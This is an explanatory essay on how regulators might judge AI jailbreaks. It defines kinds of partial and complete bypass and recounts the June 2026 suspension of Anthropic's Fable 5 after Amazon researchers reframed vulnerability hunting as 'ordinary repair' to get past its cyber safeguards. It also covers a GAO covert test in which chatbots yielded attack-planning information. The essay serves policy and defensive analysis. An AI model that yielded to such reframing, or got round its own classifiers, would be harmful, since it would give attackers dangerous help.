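# Partial and complete bypasses of AI safeguards as grounds for regulatory action

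## What counts as a partial or a complete bypass

Some artificial intelligence models can now help a user do serious damage, for instance by breaking into computer systems. Developers still sell these models to the public because they add safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving dangerous help. People keep finding ways of prompting models that get past one or more safeguards. These are called bypasses or, more often in the industry, jailbreaks. A regulator who hears of one has to decide whether the model should stay on sale, as the US government did in June 2026 when it restricted Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model. This decision is difficult partly because two people can agree that a bypass is "partial" but have quite different facts in mind.

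### How a dangerous model comes to be on general sale

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 kept its safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. When Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 cannot reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the November versions are split the same way, with Fable available to all users and Mythos to organizations that apply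 through a verification program.

The product that the public buys therefore still has the dangerous ability. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, sets out the usual justification for this in two stages. The developer first tests whether the model has abilities that could enable severe harm. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers can also filter training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, but medicine and computer security need much of the same knowledge. In practice, developers rely more on protections added later, and four of these matter here.

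In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself on examples of dangerous requests paired with refusals, and rewards the kinds of response that human or automated graders prefer. This changes how the model tends to respond but does not remove its ability to answer dangerous requests, which is why an unusual prompt can sometimes bring that ability back out.

Classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they flag as dangerous. They run alongside the main model, so a prompt that gets around the model's training still has to get past them. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin.

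Access limits determine who gets which version, as in the Fable and Mythos split. In 2025 Anthropic described manually vetting the users it exempted from certain classifiers, checking whether the organization was legitimate, whether it complied with company policy and how well it protected its information.

Monitoring happens mostly after the model has answered. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests. It has also run stronger classifiers over past conversations and hired outside firms to watch forums and black markets for signs of bypasses. A developer that finds misuse can end the session, send the case to a human reviewer or, in serious cases, report it to the police.

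Each layer of safeguards lets some attacks through, so developers rely on the layers in combination, an approach they call defense in depth. This makes it harder to say what counts as a bypass. Someone who gets a forbidden answer out of Fable 5 has bypassed the refusal training and the classifiers, but it may not be clear for days whether they have also evaded the monitoring.

### Four meanings of "partial"

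To help separate the meanings, suppose a puzzle publisher sells a chatbot that discusses crosswords, sudokus, riddles and chess problems but has safeguards to stop it from revealing solutions.

A bypass may be partial because it unblocks few kinds of task. For example, a prompt might get a chatbot to solve crosswords it is meant to refuse, but not sudokus or chess problems. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), described attacks on a single model in two areas. The team took about five hours to get past the safeguards on a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories, because companies had put dedicated effort into protecting the biological set. A regulator can therefore infer little about a strongly guarded area from a quick success in a weakly guarded one.

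A bypass may be partial because the answers it produces are incomplete. For example, a user might get a crossword chatbot to reveal the first letter of each answer but never the whole word. Anyone who scores bypasses has to decide how much of an answer is enough. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out the rules for a scheme that pays researchers for bypasses. On one weapons topic, assessors check a submission against a weighted list of elements and accept it if it scores 70% or more. An answer with real gaps can therefore earn a bounty, but whether it would help anyone do harm depends on whether the missing part is the hard part.

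The method may also work only some of the time. A third reader's trick produces a full crossword solution on one try in twenty and a polite refusal on the other nineteen. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt breaks the chemical-weapons safeguards at 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. Attackers can retry, and if each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance, a dozen attempts would give roughly even odds of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, however, and each failure gives monitoring another chance to detect the attack. It can therefore be more useful to measure how much a reliable method costs. The research group FAR.AI did so in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), testing how much an attacker would have to spend to break four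 models reliably. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing.

Finally, a bypass may defeat some layers and not others. A fourth reader talks the puzzle chatbot into writing out a solution, but a separate filter deletes the text before it reaches the screen. The chatbot's training has failed completely, yet the reader gets no solution. Developers test layers together and one at a time, as the Frontier Model Forum report describes, because testing a single layer helps to locate a weakness. People can easily mistake a result about one layer for a result about the whole product.

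These meanings vary independently, so one bypass can be partial in one sense and complete in another. For example, one sentence might get past every filter and make the chatbot print the full solution to any crossword, every time, but have no effect on other puzzles. That bypass is complete in depth, reliability and layers, and partial in the range of tasks. Another sentence might work on every kind of puzzle but get only a one-word hint. Its discoverer could fairly call it universal, although the publisher would lose far more sales to the crossword bypass.

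### Two published definitions

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day the government lifted its restrictions, sorts bypasses into three kinds. A minor bypass gets an answer to a request that the classifiers should have blocked, but the request lies in the safety margin, or sometimes in ambiguous territory just beyond it, and the core harmful behaviors stay blocked. A narrow harmful bypass unblocks a specific harmful behavior. Anthropic rates these as typically of low to moderate severity because their narrowness limits the attacker. A universal bypass unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviors with one prompt. Anthropic, which had a stake in the judgment, classed every bypass of Fable 5 reported up to that date as minor.

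The three kinds of bypass differ in two ways. The step from minor to narrow harmful reflects how dangerous the unblocked behavior is, and the step from narrow harmful to universal reflects how many behaviors the method unblocks. The scheme has no obvious place for a method that unblocks everything in the safety margin but nothing more dangerous, which would be broad and nearly harmless. The three definitions also leave out reliability. Anthropic addressed some of these problems in a draft severity framework that it published after restoring access. The draft scores the danger of what a bypass unblocks separately from its breadth, and adds scales for how easily an attacker can obtain the technique and use it.

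The "low to moderate" label for narrow bypasses is also open to dispute. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that more limited bypasses are still dangerous when they target high-risk areas. Both positions can be right about different cases, because a method that unblocks one behavior is as serious as that behavior.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines a bypass as universal if "the same additional text elicits prohibited responses across many different requests", possibly in unrelated areas. Its example is a well-known prompt from the early days of ChatGPT that users could attach to almost any forbidden question, whether about hacking, weapons or sexual content. A nonuniversal bypass works for only one prompt or a few. For officials assessing a bypass, the paper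 proposes three levels of universality: a single prompt, many prompts within one area, or many across several areas.

The two definitions come apart in a few places.

- CNAS counts prohibited responses of any kind, and Anthropic counts harmful behaviors. Text that unlocked a great many requests from the safety margin would be universal for CNAS and minor for Anthropic.
- Anthropic's universal bypass need only open one class of behavior. A method that unblocked every kind of cyberattack and no biology would qualify. On the CNAS scale it would sit at the middle level.
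- CNAS requires the same added text each time. Anthropic's draft framework asks how many tasks the same technique works on, and a technique might need fresh wording for every task. An attacker who has to rewrite the prompt for each target could have a broad bypass by Anthropic's measure and a string of nonuniversal ones by CNAS's.

Length of interaction causes further trouble. Davies reserves "universal" for bypasses that let a user carry out harmful processes needing many exchanges with the model, as opposed to getting one toxic reply. CNAS treats this as a separate matter under the name "depth", which runs from a single question and answer, through a longer conversation, to extended work that the model does on its own. (The word can mislead, since "depth" could as well describe how far into harmful content an answer goes.)

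Two accounts of early tests of Fable 5 give rather different impressions of how well its safeguards held. At launch, Anthropic reported that outside testers had found no universal bypass on long autonomous tasks, although UK AISI had "made progress towards one". CNAS, citing Anthropic's technical documentation for the model, wrote that UK AISI had a bypass for single exchanges within hours and had extended it to longer autonomous work within days. Both accounts can be true if the extended bypass worked on some long tasks but not on a whole class of them.

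### Four standards a regulator could apply

Even when everyone agrees on the facts, a regulator needs a rule for deciding what action to take. Most proposals use one of four rules. These have no settled names, so the labels here are descriptive.

Suppose a researcher reports a method for getting a safeguarded model to find one type of flaw in one type of program, a task the model's classifiers should have blocked. The method works on most tries, but nobody has managed to make it work for anything else.

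Under an any-bypass standard, any demonstrated bypass justifies restricting the model once the regulator confirms that the researcher's result is real. The regulator does not consider how dangerous the flaw-finding is or whether the method might spread to other tasks. Taken literally, the standard covers even a bypass that unlocks only harmless requests blocked as a safety margin, so a developer who blocks more of these requests also creates more possible grounds for restriction.

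Under a complete-bypass standard, only a demonstrated universal bypass justifies restriction, so the model stays on sale, though the developer may well fix the flaw. This outcome is easy to predict because the finding doesn't meet anyone's definition of universal. It would be much harder to predict for a method that unlocks all cyberattacks but no biology, so a regulator who adopted this standard would have to write down in advance which definition applied.

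Under a graded standard, the response depends on the measured severity of the bypass, so a report that one exists is not enough to decide what to do. Someone has to establish, among other things, whether the tools and models that attackers already have can find the same flaws. If they can, the regulator would probably ask for a repair and leave the model available. If no other tool can, and the flaws are in software that power grids depend on, the same narrow bypass could justify cutting off access that day. CNAS favors this approach and lists increasingly strict responses: patching the particular bypass, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to users with verified identities, and withdrawing the model from the public. Grading needs an agreed scale, and the industry has begun to propose options. The Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system in November 2026, according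 to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026).

Under an unprotected-capability standard, the regulator judges a model by what it could do if every safeguard failed. The researcher's report of a bypass would not change that judgment, because the regulator should already have kept the model off the market if it was too dangerous without safeguards, and otherwise has no reason to withdraw it. Fable 5 would get the same verdict as Mythos 5, because they are the same model without their safeguards. Developers already ask what a model could do without safeguards, but they use the answer differently. In the company frameworks that Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) discusses, a model that crosses a capability threshold may need further assessment and stronger safeguards, but the developer can still release it once those are in place.

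## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it, citing national security. Amazon had told officials that its researchers could bypass some of the model's safeguards. The order led Anthropic to cut off every user for more than two weeks. According to CNAS, it was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model. The dates are fairly well documented, but Anthropic and the administration gave very different accounts of how serious the bypass was and whether the company had refused to deal with it.

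### From release to shutdown

Anthropic and the administration were already on poor terms. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the Defense Department had designated the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

Officials also had a newer grievance about Mythos, the line of models that Anthropic had offered since April to selected organizations to find and fix flaws in their own software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organizations and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. It also cites a Washington Post account that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China.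 According to the Post, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

The government knew that the release was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had given notice several times and that the government did not object. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports Anthropic's stronger claim that the government had explicitly approved the release. An administration official told Axios that the company had known a bypass was possible and had gone ahead anyway. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said that officials had warned Anthropic to expect the release to be the first test of President Trump's June 2 executive order on AI safeguards.

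Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials suggested telling Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy did so the same day.

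Axios describes a more deliberate approach by Amazon, which called officials on Thursday night to share its report. Both versions may be accurate, since Amazon could have made more than one call. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source recalled a 1 p.m. Eastern call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic did not do so, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies this as an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to notify a particular company that it needs an export license. The letter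 required Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Willison (2026) recorded the shutdown in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a blog post named after Anthropic's own announcement. Willison had set a script to send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model replied at 9:57 p.m. and was unavailable at 9:59. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

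### The talks and the return

The administration suggested that it expected to lift the order soon. On Saturday, June 13, the presidential adviser David Sacks wrote on X that "this issue, while serious, should be easily resolved". Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, and officials told Axios that the Commerce Department would meet three of them on Monday.

Those talks ended on Tuesday, June 16, with the controls still in place. Herrera and Nolan describe an impasse and cite press accounts that officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say that no developer knows how to build such safeguards, so Anthropic would have been unable to meet this demand. By June 18, according to a Politico report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the two sides were working on a more achievable plan. Anthropic would get its models back, and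 the two sides would develop a framework for judging when a future bypass posed a serious danger.

Anthropic's negotiators also changed. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept his distance from the talks. People close to the discussions thought this had reduced friction.

The Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return first. On June 26, two weeks after the original order, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use it, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). The exemption covered a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bove reports that the list included over 100 companies and federal agencies.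 Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5.

The next day, Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to approve Fable 5, although other agencies had concluded that it could safely return. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported behavior and made several commitments about working with the government. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reproduces a post in which Lutnick wrote that the department had spent two weeks reviewing and approving Fable 5 with the company, to secure "alignment across the US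 Government". Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1.

### What the Amazon researchers got from the model

Amazon said little in public. Its spokesperson told Axios that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company does not share the details of such discussions. Most of what outsiders know about the report therefore comes from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, who both read it and thought the government had overreacted. Moussouris runs the company Luta Security, helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic sent her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her for it (quoted in Willison, 2026).

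Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, which Moussouris wrote, describes the method more fully. The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus open-source programs with publicly known vulnerabilities and new programs in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the work as ordinary repair. The researchers turned its output into scripts for testing whether the repairs worked, which took several further steps, some of them manual.

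Anthropic's two descriptions of the results differ. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which Anthropic published on June 12, the night of the shutdown, says that the company had seen the technique identify "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On June 30, Anthropic wrote that the technique had identified a number of vulnerabilities and that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. The June 12 statement doesn't mention this demonstration.

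The omission matters because showing that a flaw is exploitable gets an attacker further than knowing where it is. Anthropic's "demonstration" may have been one of the test scripts that Moussouris described. To check that a repair works, a programmer often has to trigger the flaw in the unrepaired program and then confirm that the same input no longer triggers it after the repair. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris says whether the two were the same. Someone who read only the June 12 statement would have thought the finding slightly less serious than it was.

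Neither reader says the researchers found a previously unknown vulnerability. Mayer Brown, summarizing press reports, wrote that the method gave access to unrestricted abilities such as identifying "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's makers have not yet discovered. That does not fit Moussouris's account of the test material, in which somebody had already recorded or planted each flaw. Kahn (2026) also noted in Fortune that the technique, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock what had made Mythos notable, its ability to find several vulnerabilities and chain them into a whole attack without human help.

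Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that the finding was a bypass, arguing that defenders need a model to find, repair and test flaws. This is a good argument about how much harm the behavior could cause, but Fable 5 had refused the task when the researchers asked directly. A rewording that gets a model to do what its safeguards had blocked is a bypass in the ordinary sense, even if the safeguards were too strict. Anthropic accepted the term "bypass" and called the behavior a borderline case that fell within Fable 5's safety margin.

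### Anthropic's tests on other models

Anthropic argued from the start that the bypass gave an attacker very little, because models already on sale could do the same things. On June 12 it said that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a bypass, and it named GPT-5.5 as one model with the level of ability shown in the report. By June 30 it had tested more models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported separate results for the vulnerabilities and the demonstration.

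| What Fable 5 produced in the Amazon report | Models that Anthropic named as producing the same |
|---|---|
| Identification of several software vulnerabilities | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 |
| Code demonstrating how to exploit one vulnerability | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8; GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5; Kimi K2.7 |

The three models that found the vulnerabilities are only examples, since Anthropic wrote that "many less capable models" could find them. It also wrote that every model it tested had succeeded at the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which belongs to the least powerful of its main model lines. The demonstration concerned only one flaw, probably a simple one, which may explain why more of the named models managed it than the search.

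If these results are correct, someone who used the bypass to get exactly what Amazon's researchers got could have gotten the same from Opus 4.8, the model that answered when Fable 5's classifiers blocked a request.

Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion because its best product was offline and it had filed to go public. It also designed the comparison, and its post omits success rates and the number of attempts each model needed. A model that spots a flaw once in fifty tries and one that spots it every time could both count as able to find it, though the second would be far more useful to an attacker. However, Amazon and the government had both seen the evidence and could have repeated the tests. Anthropic would have taken a considerable risk by publishing a false result while asking the same officials to let it bring the model back.

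Other specialists agreed with Anthropic, but they hadn't repeated its tests. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported on an open letter of June 15, in which dozens of security professionals asked the administration to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi could reproduce the bypass's results. According to Luta Security, Moussouris's colleagues had not read the Amazon report when they signed. Their letter is therefore stronger evidence about what these models can do in daily security work, which the signers were well placed to know, than about the particular flaws in the report.

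Anthropic also wrote that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This would be stronger evidence if CAISI had published it itself. It also concerns the strength of the safeguards, so it does not confirm the comparison with other models.

Even a flawless comparison would have covered only the tasks that Amazon's researchers chose. Several ordinary models could find the same flaws, so those tasks were too easy to show what Fable 5 might have found in harder code. Some of the flaws were also on public record, so the models may have seen descriptions of them in training. Finding out whether the bypass gave access to abilities that only a Mythos-class model has would require trying it on problems that weaker models fail. The Amazon researchers also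 ran their requests on Mythos and Opus, but Moussouris does not say how their results compared with Fable 5's.

Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". The evidence supports this well as a description of what the researchers obtained, but showing that nobody could have obtained anything worse with the same technique would require more evidence.

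### Whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw

Sacks gave the administration's version in a post on June 13. He wrote that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the bypass, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government reluctantly issued the controls after Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). He also accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", as quoted in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Senior White House officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort (cited in Fortune, 2026).

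Unnamed officials and people close to them gave similar accounts. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had at first declined to do anything, on the grounds that the bypass was "not a real issue". Another told Axios that the government would never have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

People close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. They told Fox Business that the first call included no details of the problem, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. An official said Anthropic had described Amodei, its chief executive, as out of reach at a wellness retreat. But a source close to the company said there was no retreat and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

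Part of this dispute may come from confusing a request to withdraw the model with a request to repair it. Everyone agrees that officials wanted Fable 5 withdrawn on June 12 and that Anthropic kept it running until the order arrived. People on both sides also say Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor, which an official could reasonably hear as a refusal to take the problem seriously. But declining to withdraw the model within 90 minutes doesn't amount to declining to repair it. The repair Anthropic eventually made required training a new classifier, which it could hardly have done in an afternoon, though it could have paused access while it worked, as the administration evidently wanted. The public evidence supports the charge that Anthropic would not withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but whether it also refused to work on a repair depends on private conversations that the participants remember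 differently.

### Whether the evidence was only verbal

On June 12 Anthropic complained that the government had given it "only" verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that Lutnick's letter did not explain the national security concern in any detail. Anthropic still seems to have known what the allegation was, because the same statement says it had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. Amazon had told Anthropic about the bypass, and Axios's Anthropic source said that Anthropic officials were already arguing during Friday's conversations that Amazon's method was simple and worked on other models.

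Most likely, the government supplied nothing in writing about the bypass and Anthropic got the report some other way. The company may not have been certain it had the right document. In Willison's copy of the statement from that evening, Anthropic says it reviewed "the report", whereas the version now on its website refers to "a report that we believe is the basis of the government's directive". Anthropic's complaint was therefore a fair criticism of how officials handled the case, but it does not show that the company lacked the information to judge the bypass.

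### How serious Amazon and the officials thought it was

Amazon's view is less clear than the government's reaction suggests. Axios's sources said the company's report showed how its researchers had reached parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat. Herrera and Nolan's sources, who were familiar with Amazon, said Jassy told Bessent about the bypass but also stressed a concern about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. If so, the government acted against one developer on a warning that was partly about the whole industry. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls to follow.

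Fox Business gave the most alarming description, reporting that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Axios also mentioned at least five other companies, but reported only that they had called officials, which they might have done because they had heard about Amazon's finding. Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential bypass. CyberScoop mentioned reports from Amazon and one security researcher. Fox Business gave no details of what the five companies found, and its claim about full cyber abilities conflicts with the descriptions from Anthropic and Moussouris, who had read the Amazon report. The claim would need separate evidence from the other companies to be credible.

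Officials could be worried without believing that claim. CyberScoop reports that the Amazon finding convinced them that bypasses giving access to dangerous abilities were imminent, and an official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. On this view, it matters little that Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the demonstration, because it has no comparable abilities for a bypass to expose. Anthropic and the administration could therefore have agreed on the facts in the Amazon report but disagreed about how serious the finding was.

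### Whether the bypass was the real reason

The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Citing a person familiar with the matter, Albergotti reported on June 13 that the White House acted partly because it suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised this in its conversations about the bypass. The White House told Axios that it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the customer, a global telecommunications firm, without any such threat.

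Others suspected a political motive. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict exports of AI models, but he told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised doubts about whether security concerns were driving the decision. Sacks denied that the decision was connected to the earlier Pentagon dispute.

Lutnick's order covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which gives some support to the idea that officials were worried about who had access to Mythos. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards is not an obvious reason to restrict Mythos 5, whose approved users already had the cybersecurity abilities that Fable 5 was supposed to block. According to Axios, the letter that restored Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations also discussed "diversion risks", the export-control term for the danger that a product will reach people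 who should not have it. Officials may simply have covered both products because they share one underlying model. But if they were also trying to control the spread of Mythos, the case is a less direct example of a government restricting a model because of a bypass than it first appears.

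## Establishing what a bypass reached and how severe it is

In June 2026 the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to measure how serious Amazon's finding was. Proposals followed from CNAS on June 26, Anthropic on June 30 and the Frontier Model Forum in November. Before any of them can be applied, someone has to confirm that the bypass works, identify the kind of help it unblocked, ask experts whether that help is any good, and check whether attackers could have gotten it elsewhere. It makes sense to take these steps in order because an early answer, such as finding that the bypass doesn't work, can end the inquiry.

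### Reproducing the finding

CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a standing process for new reports of bypasses. Their staff would reproduce each attack and variants of it, try it on other companies' models and then assess how severe it is. They would also share the result across the government and decide how much they could safely publish.

In June, the closest equivalent was Amazon's chief executive mentioning the bypass on a call about something else. Outside researchers also have few formal ways to report a bypass. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers of leading models that offer any concrete way to do so, and that both run bounty programs for outputs related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it also invited researchers to submit cyber bypasses through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security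 flaws.

Reproducing the reported answer once confirms that the report is genuine but little else. Assessors also need to know the product version, the type of account, how many attempts the method takes and how much of the work the tester did between the model's replies. They should test the public product with every safeguard running. Trying variants helps to show whether the researcher found one odd prompt or a weakness that many prompts could exploit. But each extra tester learns the method, which is a good reason to keep this work within one or two agencies.

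### Identifying the kind of use

Many cybersecurity tasks are "dual use", meaning that they help both attackers and defenders. Someone who scans a program for flaws may want to repair them or use them to break in. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers therefore have to weigh the benefits to defenders when deciding which safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories and aims Fable 5's classifiers mainly at the two most dangerous.

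| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants the classifiers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing malware or ransomware; sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorized break-in tests; writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
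| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging; writing secure code; repairing known flaws; analyzing logs | Allow, accepting some mistaken blocks |

Prohibited uses offer attackers far more than they offer defenders. High-risk dual uses are part of security professionals' daily work, and their legitimacy depends on who is doing the work and with whose permission, which a classifier usually cannot check. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the categories as a way to decide whether Fable 5 should allow, monitor or block a request.

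The safety margin exists because no classifier can separate the categories perfectly. Anthropic can move the boundary so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. This catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic set a larger margin for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

A bypass can defeat a classifier without reaching anything dangerous. Suppose the puzzle publisher's filter blocks every message that mentions a clue number, because such messages often lead to requests for solutions. If a reader gets past the filter and learns how many letters 14 Across has, the bypass has revealed only what anyone could learn by counting the squares on the printed grid.

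Vulnerability finding is harder to classify because its category depends on the result. If a user asks Fable 5 to look for flaws in a program, the request is low-risk when other models could find the same flaws and high-risk when they could not. The classifier has to categorize the request before anyone knows what the model will find. Assessors can see the output, but they can't categorize the request until they have compared that output with what other tools produce.

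Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained seems to belong in the lower two categories. They got Fable 5 to find flaws that other models could also find, which is low-risk dual use, and to repair code, which is benign. The code demonstrating how to exploit one flaw is harder to place there. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and, unlike with finding flaws, makes no exception for what other models can also do. It says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits because attackers can sometimes build them from public reports of a flaw. Anthropic's judgment that the whole bypass fell within the safety margin therefore fits the flaw-finding better than the demonstration. The judgment is easier to defend if the demonstration was only a script to check a repair, but someone with the right expertise would have to read the code to determine that.

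### Asking experts to grade the output

A model can break its rules and still give useless advice. Under Anthropic's draft framework, assessors should lower the score if a method produces many answers and an expert has to pick out the few that work, because the attacker still has to supply that expert judgment. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to check the answers for more than plausibility.

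The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested four chatbots in spring 2026 and released the results in November. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced information that could help someone plan an attack. Two gave information about an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

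GAO chose the four platforms because they were the most used in April 2026, and assigned them to the two scenarios at random. It labeled them A to D in the results so that readers could not match results to companies. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the full report, adds that the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. Prepared prompts from public sources failed on every platform. The investigators then got past the safeguards with what GAO calls common techniques, which it did not publish. They planned to end each test when the platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. Every platform produced such information in less than 12 hours.

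The investigators then checked the plans. According to Brinsa, they consulted a bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electric companies. They also located and photographed suggested materials, found out whether buying them would trigger a reporting requirement, and visited suggested locations. They built nothing, and GAO acknowledged that it had not verified every step because of safety concerns and lack of time.

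These checks make the result much stronger than a count of refusals. The platforms' safeguards responded in every case, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. Some of this happened after the investigators already had their plans. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account after testing had ended and two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, though GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were deliberate.

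OpenAI's reply to GAO shows why experts should read whole conversations. According to Brinsa, the company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three fell short of its current policy. GAO judged that the information obtained from each platform, taken together, was viable for planning an attack. Both judgments could be right, because a plan can be dangerous even if almost every answer behind it was acceptable by itself, and a reviewer who grades one answer at a time could easily miss the danger.

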